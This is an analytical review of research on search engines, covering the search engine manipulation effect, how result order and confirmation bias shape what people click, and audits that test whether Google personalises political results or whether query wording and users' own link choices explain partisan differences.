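In their 2015 paper, Epstein and Robertson tested whether the order of search results could change how people vote, an influence they called the search engine manipulation effect. They recruited 102 people in San Diego and asked them about the 2010 Australian election, because Americans were unlikely to have an opinion on it. Participants read short biographies of the two candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine and answered again.

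The search engine listed 30 real web pages, six per results page, and everyone could open all of them. One group's list began with the pages most favourable to Gillard and ended with those most favourable to Abbott. A second group saw the reverse order, and a third saw a mixed list that favoured neither.

Two more experiments of the same size disguised the slant by moving a page that favoured the other candidate into fourth or third place. A fourth experiment repeated the better-disguised version online with 2,100 Americans. The fifth took place during India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 voters recruited as undecided, who knew the three candidates well.

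Epstein and Robertson measured the effect as "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in the number of people who chose the candidate their list favoured. The table also shows the share of people who chose that candidate, excluding those who saw a mixed list.

| Experiment | Before searching | After searching | Vote manipulation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. San Diego | 46% | 68% | 48.4% |
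| 2. San Diego, slight disguise | 44% | 72% | 63.3% |
| 3. San Diego, better disguise | 44% | 60% | 36.7% |
| 4. United States, online | 50% | 69% | 37.1% |
| 5. India, during the election | 34% | 37% | 10.6% |

In the online experiment, support for the candidate the list favoured rose by 19 percentage points, which is 37.1 per cent of the original 50. People who saw the mixed list also moved towards Gillard, by 6 points. Each slanted list still raised support for its candidate by 18 or 19 points more than the mixed list did.

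The computer scientist Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that vote manipulation power adds up the shifts towards all the candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. She is right that it exaggerates how many people change their vote, by a factor of about two in an even race between two candidates. But Epstein and Robertson also used it to estimate how big a winning margin a slanted ranking could overturn. With two candidates it works for that purpose, because each person who switches changes the margin by two votes. A shift from 50–50 to 69–31 produces a margin of about 37 points. With three candidates the measure stops working, and in Zweig's hypothetical example it reaches 110 per cent.

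The paper's widely quoted claim is that slanted rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". The four American experiments easily exceed this figure, but the Indian one comes close to it only after an adjustment. In India, the favoured candidates gained 77 votes among 2,150 people (3.6 per cent). Epstein and Robertson left out 56 people who had moved away from the candidate their list favoured, which raised vote manipulation power from 10.6 to 19.8 per cent. They justified this by arguing that a search company could avoid sending slanted results to people likely to react against them.

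That adjustment is hard to defend. A company would have to know in advance who would react badly, and some of the 56 may just have been wavering. The published figures imply that 133 people switched to the favoured candidate. If 100 people had switched each way at random, leaving out those who switched away from that candidate would have made no effect look like a gain of 100 votes. The Indian experiment also had no group with a mixed list, so we can't tell how many people would have switched anyway.

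An even larger figure, 80 per cent, comes from moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. Epstein and Robertson compared many overlapping groups and picked out the extremes. Zweig points out that anyone who checks enough small groups will find a large effect in one of them by chance.

People who knew more about the candidates were less influenced by the order of results. In the online experiment, vote manipulation power was 19.3 per cent among people who said they were familiar with the candidates and 38.7 per cent among the rest. Later experiments by Epstein's group found effects of a similar size, again mostly among people without firm opinions. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports 44.1 per cent for a group of 208 people who saw ordinary slanted results. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* found shifts of 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 per cent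 on three topics.

These experiments sorted 30 pages from most to least favorable to one candidate, which no ordinary search engine would do. They therefore show what a deliberate manipulator could do, not what relevance ranking does. Most participants also had no firm belief to confirm, so the experiments are better evidence of how searching can create an opinion than of how it preserves one.

### Order changes what people read

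A slanted order could change opinions in two ways. People might read more pages from the side at the top, or they might read both sides equally but give more weight to the higher-ranked pages. Both could have happened in Epstein and Robertson's experiments with two candidates, because at least five of the six results on the first page of a slanted list favoured the same candidate.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to isolate any extra weight people might give to higher results. They studied 364 people with mild views on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Everyone saw ten results, five on each side, and had to spend at least two minutes on them. The most slanted order put all five results for one side first, the least slanted mixed the two sides, and a third fell in between. Half of the lists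 favoured one side and half favoured the other.

Seventy per cent of people changed their rating, and the average change across all participants was about one point on a seven-point scale. The size of the change did not differ significantly between the three orders. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if the order made no difference as if it did.

But this test did not account for the direction of the change. Suppose a list with supporters of zoos first raises everyone's rating by one point, and the reverse list lowers everyone's by one point. The average size of the change is one point in both groups, and it would be the same for a mixed list that moves half of its readers up a point and half down a point. The test would therefore show no effect of order, even though the order had determined which way people moved.

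Draws and colleagues also published the averages by direction. In the table, "for" means the order favoured results supporting the proposition, and "against" means it favoured results opposing it.

| Order | Supporting pages among those clicked, for / against | Average change in rating, for / against |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 53% / 49% | +0.13 / +0.11 |
| In between | 66% / 44% | +0.21 / +0.04 |
| One side first | 74% / 32% | +0.50 / −0.17 |

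With the most slanted lists, people ended up 0.67 of a point apart depending on which side came first. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but Draws and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. The result fits the rest of the table, in which clicks and ratings both move further apart as the order becomes more slanted.

The order seems to have affected people's views by changing what they read. People who clicked on a larger share of supporting pages tended to become more supportive, with a correlation of 0.34. Another 77 people clicked on equal numbers of pages from each side, and which side the order favoured made no detectable difference to their views. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that people give extra weight to higher results, but it is weak because the group was small and included people who had seen mixed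 lists.

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, attribute the effect largely to order. This is compatible with the earlier account if order matters mainly because people stop reading before they reach the other side. The ratings in *The Answer Bot Effect* also suggest that the content persuaded people. The average impression of the favoured candidate hardly changed, from 7.1 to 6.9, while that of the opponent fell from 7.1 to 4.4, apparently because people had read criticism of the opponent and believed it.

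### When people already have a view

Draws and colleagues found no sign that people preferred pages they agreed with. Those who leaned slightly towards a proposition clicked on the same share of supporting pages as those who leaned slightly against it. But the study included only people with mild views, who had little reason to defend them.

Political views can change where people look. Ekström, Niehorster and Olsson (2022), in *Self-imposed filter bubbles*, tracked people's eyes as they read a mock Google page with links from across the political spectrum. People tended to look at links from their own side and then click on them. The usual preference for the top links was not detectable when those links came from the other side. Selection therefore began while people were scanning the page, which a record of clicks alone would have missed.

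In *Adapting the Selective Exposure Perspective to Algorithmically Governed Platforms*, Slechten and colleagues (2021) had participants look for social and political information in a version of Google whose rankings the researchers had altered, and followed them from their first query until they had found what they needed. The altered rankings affected what participants saw, but they still kept their exposure in line with their prior beliefs. People given a fixed list of results have fewer ways to do this, since they can't try another query, for example.

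Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, tested the effect of list order against that of people's existing beliefs. They recruited 1,321 people who had an opinion on zoos, homework, school uniforms or social networks. Each person did three searches and had to open at least three results each time. The researchers ordered the results according to each person's view. The table covers the first search for three kinds of list, each with five results for each side of the issue.

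| | Agreeing results first | Balanced order | Opposing results first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of clicks | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Average lowest position clicked | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Clicks on agreeing results | 65% | 50% | 48% |
| People who clicked on both sides | 67% | 93% | 91% |

Agreeing results got 65 per cent of clicks when they came first and 48 per cent when the opposing results did. If only position mattered, the second figure should have been about 35 per cent. It was higher because people clicked on more results and went further down the list when the opposing results came first. Multiplying the averages suggests that people clicked on roughly 2.5 agreeing results whichever side came first, but on 1.3 opposing results when the agreeing ones came first and 2.8 when the opposing ones did.

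This looks like confirmation bias, because people went down the list mainly when the results they agreed with were at the bottom. Someone who just wanted to hear both sides would have done so whichever side was at the top. But the bias was limited. People still opened the opposing results at the top, and they clicked equally on both sides when the order was balanced.

Changing which pages were in the list had a much larger effect than changing their order. When eight of the ten results agreed with the person, about 85 per cent of clicks went to agreeing results. When only two agreed, in eighth and tenth place, about 9 per cent did. People can scroll down to pages they agree with, but they can't click on pages that aren't in the list. This is a reason to worry more about a directional query that removes one side from the results page than about one that moves it down a few places.

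The differences in clicks led to no detectable differences in belief. Whatever lists they saw, people's opinions weakened by an average of 0.8 points over the three searches, on a scale where the strongest opinion was 3. Almost all of the change came after the first search. Wang and Liu suggest that participants may have thought the study expected them to change their minds. The result is only weak evidence that slanted lists are harmless, because people spent about 10 to 15 seconds on each page they opened, hardly enough time to follow an argument. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, by contrast, reports that shifts in opinion can grow as people see more content slanted in the same direction.

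Wang and Liu found that the timing of slanted lists mattered for people who described themselves as less open to opposing views. They had divided participants in several ways before finding this, and some groups had as few as 19 people, so it may be a chance result.

Firm beliefs also limited how much rankings changed people's answers to medical questions that have an agreed answer, such as whether congestive heart failure is a heart attack. *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* found that changing the order and availability of answers shifted some beliefs. Strongly held beliefs were difficult to change, and showing people results that contradicted those beliefs could be counterproductive. On the whole, searching changed beliefs only slightly, and more often towards "yes" than "no".

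### Do clicks feed back into the ranking?

If a search engine learns from clicks, people who click on pages they agree with could push those pages up the list for others, and position bias would then bring the pages still more clicks. Wang and Liu mention this loop as a possible consequence of biased searching, but their experiment could not test it because the lists did not respond to clicks.

A simple model shows how the loop might work. Suppose two equally good pages match the query "caffeine and health", one about benefits and one about risks. Of searchers, 60 per cent like coffee and 40 per cent are wary of it. In any position, a page gets clicks from 30 per cent of the people who agree with it and 20 per cent of those who don't. The benefits page then gets clicks from 26 per cent of all searchers (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20), and the risks page from 24 per cent. An engine that ranked the pages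 by these rates would put benefits first for everybody, including those wary of coffee.

Position bias can hide this small preference. Suppose the risks page starts in first place, and first place brings 1.85 times as many clicks as second, the ratio in the analysis of 300 million clicks. The risks page would get about 44 clicks for every 26 on the benefits page. An engine that ranked pages by raw clicks would keep it on top indefinitely, although slightly more people prefer the benefits page. Engineers can correct for this by estimating how many clicks each position brings, for example by occasionally swapping results. After the correction, a page no longer gets credit for clicks that came from its high position, but the majority's preference for agreeable pages then determines the order.

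For a neutral query, the loop would favour whichever view most searchers held. It would strengthen confirmation bias for the majority and work against it for everyone else, who would see more pages they disagreed with. For a directional query, it would tend to make the results fit the query better, because the caffeine survey suggests that about 60 per cent of people who write such a query already lean the same way. The model therefore again predicts a gap of only 26 to 24, which other ranking signals, such as words in a page's title, could easily outweigh.

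Evidence supports several parts of the loop. People click more on higher results even when the order is random. Ekström and colleagues' eye-tracking study found that people click on links from their own side, and *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) found a similar preference in real Google use. Semantic Scholar trained its ranking on clicks. But these findings come from different systems, and none shows that pages rose in a real ranking because people agreed with them. Testing that would require running two versions of an engine side by side, with only one learning from clicks, and comparing their results over time.

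## How different are the results when two people type the same words?

A search engine that ranked pages by everybody's clicks would show everybody the same list. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser warned about websites that instead choose material to suit each person, leaving everyone in "a unique universe of information". One of his examples, as Krafft, Gamer and Zweig recount in *What did you see?* (2019), was a pair of friends who searched Google for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and got very different results. The journalist Jacob Weisberg then asked five people to run searches and found that their results were much alike, but both tests were too small to settle the question.

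If Pariser is right, people who type the same words at the same moment should get substantially different results, and the differences should fit what each of them already believes. Only differences that fit their beliefs would feed confirmation bias. When two people search for a chain of shops and each gets their local branches, the results are personalised, but not by opinion. *In Search of the Climate Change Filter Bubble* therefore proposes checking whether people with strong opposing views get pages that argue for their own side. Most audits have measured only how much the lists differ.

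### Separating personalisation from noise

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), the most thorough early audit, lists several reasons besides index updates why two people can get different results by chance. A search engine's data centres don't always return the same results, and search engines also test altered results on some users. On Google, one search could also affect others made within about ten minutes. For example, after a search for "hawaii", a search for the clothes shop Urban Outfitters brought up its branches in Hawaii.

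Hannák and colleagues dealt with these problems by running all the searches for a query at the same time, sending them to the same data centre and waiting 11 minutes before the next query. They also used identical control accounts that did the same things at the same time. Any difference between two controls' results is noise, so only differences beyond that count as personalisation.

Suppose a coffee lover and a coffee sceptic both search for "caffeine and health", and two identical new accounts do the same. Each letter stands for a page.

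| Searcher | Results, from first to tenth |
|---|---|
| Coffee lover | A B C D E F G H I J |
| Coffee sceptic | B A C D E F G H K L |
| Control 1 | A B C D E F G H I J |
| Control 2 | A B C D E F G H I K |

The lover and the sceptic share eight of their ten results, while identical control accounts share nine. Personalisation can therefore account for only about one result in ten, though other measures give a different impression.

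| Measure | Lover and sceptic | Two controls |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with different pages | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Jaccard index | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Rank-biased distance | 0.31 | under 0.01 |

Comparing the lists position by position counts the swap of A and B as two differences, although both people get both pages. The Jaccard index, which ignores order, is the number of shared pages divided by the number of distinct pages across both lists. It is 8/12 for the lover and the sceptic and 9/11 for the controls.

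Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. For two lists *S* and *T*, it is

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|S_{1:d}\cap T_{1:d}|}{d}$$

The fraction is the share of the top *d* results that the two lists have in common. The formula averages these shares over every depth *d*, with weights that are multiplied by *p* at each step down the list. The distance is 1 minus the overlap. *Digital Gatekeeping* (Damião, Reis and colleagues, 2025) sets *p* to 0.7, which gives the first place alone 30 per cent of the weight. The table uses the same value and assumes that the lists continue with the same overlap after the tenth result. Almost all of the 0.31 comes from swapping A and B.

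None of these measures reflects what the pages say. If all twelve pages gave the same balanced account of caffeine, the differences between the lists would not matter.

### Mostly location and login

Hannák and colleagues collected data in autumn 2012 and spring 2013 from 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, whose browsers automatically ran 80 searches each. Two new accounts served as controls and ran every search at the same time. On Google, a real user's result at a given position was 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ from a control's than the two controls' results were to differ from each other. On Bing, the figure was 15.8 points. Results near the top differed less than those further down.

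The researchers found that most of the differences in Google's most personalised results came from location. The names of shops such as Gap and Home Depot were among the most personalised queries, though "greece" and "human rights" also made the top ten. The least personalised included "what is gout" and "what is lupus". Everyday health questions, where a slanted query can easily bring up slanted results, therefore seem to be among the searches that personalisation affects least.

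Even at worst, differences of this size would slant a results page only slightly. On a page of ten, 11.7 per cent is about 1.2 results. If Google had replaced that many balanced results with ones wholly on the user's side, the average slant would have moved by 0.12 on the scale from −1 to +1. The real shift must be much smaller, since many of the differences were local branches or changes of order.

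To find out what triggered personalisation, Hannák and colleagues created accounts that differed in one respect and had them run 120 queries a day for 30 days. Only location and being logged in measurably changed the results. Age, gender, browser, past searches, past clicks and browsing history had no detectable effect. For accounts in different American states, the Jaccard index on Google averaged 0.91, the value you would get if half the pairs of lists were identical and the other half differed by one page.

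One of these experiments tested Pariser's idea almost directly. Each account searched for news 24 times a day and clicked on the same news site, such as Fox News, whenever it appeared in the top ten results. After 30 days, the sites ranked no higher for the accounts that clicked on them than for an account that clicked on nothing.

### Political searches by real people

New accounts have short histories, so later audits used real people's browsers. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) used a browser extension that 187 Americans installed in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. The extension searched Google for political terms such as "Mike Pence" and "liberal", and for Google's suggestions for those terms. It ran each search in a normal window and a private one at the same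 time. The private window did not send the browser's cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor.

The two windows gave fairly similar results. The differences were 19.3 per cent larger for people logged in to a Google account, and overall they were about the same for Democrats and Republicans. People with mild opinions of Trump, whether for or against, had the most personalised results, which would be surprising if Google mainly tailored results to strong partisans. Both windows used the same internet connection, so the comparison leaves out the effect of location. The study also had no second private window to measure noise.

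*Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) examined whether people's search results leaned towards their own politics. It scored each website by how often registered Republicans and Democrats had shared links to it on Twitter, and found little evidence of a filter bubble among the 187 participants.

The largest audit took place before the German election of September 2017. More than 1,500 volunteers let a browser plug-in search Google every few hours for the names of seven parties and nine politicians. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018), the project's longer report, found that two people searching for a politician at the same time shared 7.2 to 8.1 links on average, out of just over nine. For parties, they shared 4.7 to 7.0 out of eight or nine.

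Krafft and colleagues concluded that there was so little room for personalisation that any filter bubble was negligible. The number of links that differed between people is an upper limit on personalisation, because some of the differences were noise and many others were regional. Of the 4,754 websites in the results, 3,947 belonged to parties or politicians, and most of those were for local branches. People in Hamburg and Munich who search for the same party may therefore get different links whatever their politics. The study had no new accounts to act as controls, so it could not measure how much of the difference was noise.

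An average can also hide a small group with unusual results. In searches for the far-right AfD, pairs of people shared seven links on average, but about one pair in ten shared only two. If 5 per cent of the volunteers had very different results from everyone else, that could explain the figure, because about 9.5 per cent of all pairs would contain one person from that small group and one from the rest.

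DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google by promising privacy, reached the opposite conclusion in 2018. According to Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating ‘filter bubble’*, 87 American adults searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at the same time, in private and normal windows, and got varied results. TechNewsWorld reported that private results differed between people more than twice as much as one person's private results differed from their normal ones. Google replied that search personalisation was mostly a myth.

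DuckDuckGo took this as a sign that Google tailors results even in private windows. Noise and location could explain it equally well, because both vary between people whichever window they use. If cookies and logins had been the main cause, switching to a private window should have changed a person's results much more than it did. Identical control accounts in the same places would have helped distinguish these explanations.

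### Signs that history matters

The clearest evidence for Pariser comes from Google News, which is separate from Google's ordinary search. In 2019, Le and colleagues trained some accounts to look liberal and others to look conservative. According to the summary in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), Google News results then leaned left for the liberal accounts and right for the conservative ones. This could be consistent with the audits of ordinary search. Hannák and colleagues had found that the news boxes on ordinary results pages were the same for everyone, and suspected that Google and Bing tailored news only on their news sites. In 2023, Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra found no evidence of personalisation in YouTube's search.

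*Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (Matter, Hodler and Ladwig, 2022) found that past browsing affected the results of ordinary Google searches during the elections. The researchers ran 150 bots (automated browsers that imitate people) from October 2020 to February 2021, with two Democratic, two Republican and two non-partisan bots in each of 25 cities. The partisan bots visited partisan websites and ran partisan searches every day, without logging in to Google. Each day, all the bots also searched for the same popular election terms.

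On average, two bots shared about six of their eight websites. Some of the difference was noise, but a site was also more likely to appear if the bot had visited it before. Even so, Democratic bots did not get more liberal results than Republican ones. Earlier visits mostly helped popular, fairly centrist sites, while strongly partisan sites ranked too low for a small boost to bring them onto the first page.

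A bot's city mattered more than its politics. Bots in Democratic cities got more liberal results than bots in Republican cities, mainly because Google showed each bot local news sites. Since people often live among others who share their views, local results could match their beliefs even if Google doesn't know their politics. But a liberal in a conservative city would get the same conservative local paper as the neighbours, which would work against confirmation bias.

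In spring 2024, Damião and colleagues used bots in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York to study searches about the Israel–Palestine conflict. Some of the bots first visited 20 news pages, either about the conflict or about subjects such as films and sport. The table gives the average rank-biased distance between two bots' results for ten queries about the conflict.

| Bots compared | Google | DuckDuckGo | Yahoo |
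|---|---|---|---|
| Neither had a browsing history | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| One had read about the conflict | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| One had read other news | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Browsing history made a statistically significant difference only on Google, where it roughly doubled the distance. This is surprising because Google says it doesn't use browsing history to personalise results, and the bots had no Google accounts. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the measure depends so heavily on which result comes first. Swapping the top two results adds 0.30 to the distance, so swapping them in 40 per cent of comparisons, with no other changes, would produce the 0.12 increase.

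Reading about films or sport changed the results almost as much as reading about the conflict, so Google may have treated browsers with any history differently from blank ones, without tailoring the results to what the bots had read. The researchers did not give some bots pro-Israeli articles and others pro-Palestinian ones, so the audit can't show whether results confirm what people believe.

Location alone made no statistically significant difference on Google, but location and browser language together did. Damião and colleagues had people and ChatGPT rate the news articles, and both sets of ratings suggested that bots in different countries got coverage with different leanings. ChatGPT called many more articles neutral than the human raters did, so the amount of slant is uncertain. If the differences are real, they would put whole countries in separate bubbles, and people on both sides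 of a domestic argument would see the same coverage.

### What the audits miss

Researchers chose the queries in all these audits, and their choice affects how much the results differ. A search for a politician's name brings up the politician's own website, social media accounts and Wikipedia page, which leaves little space for anything else. Hannák and colleagues found that politics was the most personalised of their 12 categories, so a list of names or factual questions could miss much of the personalisation in searches for political arguments. Giving everyone the same query also removes any differences that would come from people's own wording.

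Bots let researchers change one thing at a time, but 20 page visits or a few months of browsing can't reproduce years of somebody's history. Search engines may also treat a browser differently if they detect that it is automated. Using real people's browsers avoids these problems, but volunteers are not typical. Only 22 per cent of the 187 Americans (about 41 people) had a positive opinion of Trump, and the German project recruited partly through the news site Spiegel Online.

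Like the website counts in audits of query wording, the Twitter-based scores that Robertson and colleagues used can't distinguish between opposing articles on the same site.

The results also go out of date. Hannák and colleagues warned that theirs might hold for only a short time, and the engine they tested had no AI-written summaries. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only briefly. Google may have started using browsing history after 2013, or the later audits may have detected an effect that was already there. Nobody can tell which unless the same test was run in both periods.

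Robertson and colleagues suggest pairing people from opposite parties in the same region and running the same searches in their browsers at the same time. A control for each person would measure the noise. Raters who did not know whose results they were reading could judge whether the pages favored that person's side. This audit would test both of Pariser's predictions, but finding enough well-matched pairs would be difficult.

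## Which matters more: personalisation, wording or the choice of links?

Audits that give everyone the same query can't compare personalisation with wording, but three studies allow at least part of the comparison. In an experiment with automated browsers, the sources Google returned depended on the query and not on the search history. A study of students searching about abortion found signs that both mattered. The third study recorded what several hundred Americans saw on Google and which sites they visited in two election years. Google showed strong Republicans and strong Democrats much the same news sites, but the two groups differed more in the sites they opened.

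This last finding is awkward for anyone who blames wording, because these people typed their own queries.

### Students searching about abortion

*Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* (Habib, Stoldt and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 227 students, nearly all aged 18 to 20, at a large university on the American East Coast. The survey took place in June 2022, the month the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and used nine questions to place each student on a scale from pro-choice to pro-life.

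They then asked the students to imagine coming across posts on social media and to write a Google query to learn more. One post was about a doctor fired for performing an abortion, one about a Catholic bishop who had to step down over his position on abortion, and one about an illegal sale of fetuses by Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions. A fourth post, included for comparison, was about the benefits of washing chicken before cooking it. The students ran these searches on their own computers and pasted in the whole results page.

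The researchers compared the websites, titles and snippets that the two camps received, ignoring their order. They also shuffled the students into random groups 10,000 times to measure how much difference chance alone would produce. The results of the pro-life and pro-choice students were at least 16 per cent more dissimilar than those of the random groups. The 16 per cent is a relative increase, not the share of results that differed. If the random groups scored 0.50 on a measure of dissimilarity, the two camps would have scored at least 0.58. For the chicken query, the camps' results did not differ.

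The students' queries also differed, but without openly taking sides (for example, "doctor fired for abortions" and "catholic bishop steps down abortion"). According to the researchers' software, the two camps' queries were alike in style and meaning and differed only in vocabulary. (The paper calls this difference significant but prints "p > 0.05", presumably by mistake.) Wording may therefore convey a searcher's belief to the search engine even when a human coder would call the query neutral. But the software measured meaning by how closely each word was associated with "pro-life" and "pro-choice", so it could have missed a lean that a person would notice.

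Habib and colleagues removed personalisation by rerunning the students' queries on laboratory computers with blank profiles. The students' attitudes still affected the results through their vocabulary, about as strongly as before. This is the study's firmest finding, because with blank profiles the students' attitudes could have affected the results only through the words they used.

It is harder to say how much personalisation had added. The share of the variation in results that the statistical model explained (R²) fell from 0.5 on the students' own computers to 0.3 with blank profiles in the laboratory. But the move to the laboratory could have changed both the explained variation and the total, so these figures don't show that wording produced three fifths of the effect and personalisation the rest. The drop itself is also uncertain, because an earlier passage in the paper gives 0.3 for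 the students' own computers.

Students' attitudes did not significantly predict their results after the model accounted for wording, as they should have if Google had used search histories to match results to students' beliefs. But the model might have missed such an effect because it measured how far each student's results were from those of neutral students, not in which direction they differed.

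Habib and colleagues conclude that personalisation had more influence than wording on which sources appeared. On their own computers, pro-life students got more results from right-leaning sources and pro-choice students more from left-leaning ones. Pro-life students also got more low-credibility sites when they searched for the Planned Parenthood story. With blank profiles, the difference in political leaning shrank and the difference in credibility was no longer detectable.

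However, the second round of searches was run on different computers and also later. Abortion news was changing quickly that summer, so Google may have had different articles to show by then. Unlike Hannák and colleagues, Habib and colleagues report no simultaneous control accounts to rule this out.

*Searching for Affirmation* (2025), the version published by the Association for Computing Machinery, blames "partisan audiences" in its subtitle. The 2024 version suggests how this might work, though the researchers say the mechanism is speculation and did not test it. Pro-life students use the same words as earlier pro-life searchers, and Google may have learned which pages those searchers clicked on. It would then show the students the same pages without knowing anything about them. The researchers call this personalisation, but under this mechanism anyone who typed the same words would get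 the same results. Some of the disagreement over the main driver is therefore only about what to call this.

### Changing the query and the history separately

People's queries and search histories both reflect their beliefs, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *It matters how you google it?* (2024) avoided this problem by using automated agents, which can be given any combination of history and query. Comparing two agents that differ only in their history, or only in the wording of their query, shows the effect of that difference.

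The agents searched Google for immigration and climate change. Earlier research had linked people's queries on both topics to their politics, and *Searching differently?*, the Dutch survey described earlier, also studied them. The experiment recorded which sources and kinds of source appeared, and which extra features Google added to the page. The choice of query substantially changed which sources appeared, but personalisation did not. The paper recommends that researchers study which queries people choose instead of holding queries constant, as most audits have done.

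The design is cleaner than that of the abortion study, but the result depends on how much the experimenter varies the wording and the search histories. "Help for refugees" and "cost of asylum" are searches for different information, so a good search engine should return different pages for them. Scripted histories also have the same weakness here as in the earlier audits with bots. Personalisation would have a better chance of outweighing wording in an experiment that compared near-synonyms typed into two people's real accounts. Like most of those audits, the experiment measured how much the sources differed, not whether they agreed with the searcher.

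Agents have no beliefs that could bias what they choose to read, so testing the third explanation, the choice of links, requires records of what real people click. Puschmann and colleagues note that studies of result lists have generally been unable to take these clicks into account.

### What people saw and what they opened

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) collected such records around the American elections of 2018 and 2020 for *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. The figures below come from the 2022 version, which analysed the search results of 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The version published in *Nature* in 2023 analysed those of 275 and 418 people, according to Northeastern University, where some of the researchers worked.

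Participants installed a browser extension that saved every Google results page they saw during normal computer use. The researchers measured exposure (the links on those pages), follows (the links people visited straight from the results) and overall engagement (everything they visited in the browser, however they got there). They considered only news sites and used the Twitter-based scores described earlier, which run from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). The table shows how much further right the average strong Republican's news was than the average strong Democrat's.

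| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Opened from Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Robertson and colleagues compare the gap of 0.037 to the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, and the gap of 0.134 to the distance between Fox News and the further-right website Breitbart. Even the largest gap is about a tenth of the scale, so the average strong partisan was far from seeing entirely separate news, on or off Google.

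The researchers also tested whether wording explained the differences. They reduced the queries to a few numerical features based on which words tend to occur together. In both years, these features were related to the political leaning of the sites Google showed. In 2020, strong Republicans got slightly more right-leaning results than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once they controlled for wording.

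Wording did not fully explain the difference in what people opened. Strong Republicans still followed links to more right-leaning sites than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents, so the evidence that people choose agreeable links on Google comes only from strong Republicans. In overall engagement, however, both groups favoured news from their own side.

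Scientific American's headline, *People, Not Google's Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan 'Bubbles' Online*, gives the usual reading of the study by Robertson and colleagues. They count the wording of a query as a user's choice, along with clicking a link or going straight to a website, and they write that queries largely explain the small differences in exposure. Their findings are evidence against personalisation as the main driver, but they don't show that clicks matter and wording doesn't.

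### If wording matters, why were the results so similar?

Ekström and colleagues found that the leaning of Swedish search phrases explained more than a third of the variation in how their results leaned. The Americans in Robertson's study chose their own search terms, yet Democrats and Republicans saw similar news. We would expect a larger difference if their politics influenced their wording and their wording influenced their results.

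Wording can change results a great deal yet make little difference between the parties' results, because members of both parties type much the same queries. Suppose that 17 per cent of political queries take a side, the share Leung and Urminsky's survey found for nuclear energy, and that opposite queries return sites 0.6 apart on the Twitter-based scale. If 60 per cent of each party's slanted queries favour its own side, the two parties' results will differ by only 0.02 (0.17 × 0.2 × 0.6). If all of them do, the difference will be about 0.10. Robertson and colleagues measured gaps of 0.062 and 0.037, which are within this range.

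Most searches aren't political, which should shrink the gap further. The extension recorded searches for recipes and film times as well as for candidates, and a news site can turn up for any of them. Even political searches are often just a name. In *Searching for Elected Officials*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched Google for the names of American politicians and found no significant difference in the partisanship of the results between Democrats and Republicans. Google also ranked the politicians' own pages above news sites.

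Non-political searches may also make the choice of links look more important than it was. In a hypothetical set of 100 results pages with news links, 40 come from searches for political news, where the parties' results are 0.1 apart, and the other 60 are the same for both parties. The average gap in exposure is 0.04. If people open news links only when they are searching for political news, and choose among those links at random, the gap in the sites they open is 0.1. These figures nearly match those for 2020, even though nobody in the example prefers links that fit their politics.

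Accounting for wording should remove some of this distortion, but a few numerical features can't fully describe what a person is searching for. A more direct check would compare each link a person opened with the news links they skipped on the same page. The experiments by Wang and Liu and by Ekström, Niehorster and Olsson avoid this problem by controlling what was on the page, and both found that people preferred links they agreed with. Choice therefore probably matters, but perhaps less than the difference between 0.037 and 0.096 suggests.

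Another reply is that scores for whole sites hide the slant of individual pages, as Robertson and colleagues acknowledge. But this problem affects all three rows of the table, because the scores would also miss a reader's choice between two opposing articles in the same newspaper.

Scoring links by site probably affects the estimate for wording most. A relevance ranking matches the query to the text of each page, while a loyal reader can choose a link by the site's name without reading the title. A measure based on sites will therefore detect loyalty better than the effect of wording. How much it misses depends on the subject. In American political news, an outlet's politics are a fair guide to its articles, so the measure may miss only a moderate amount, but for caffeine the site scores would be almost useless.

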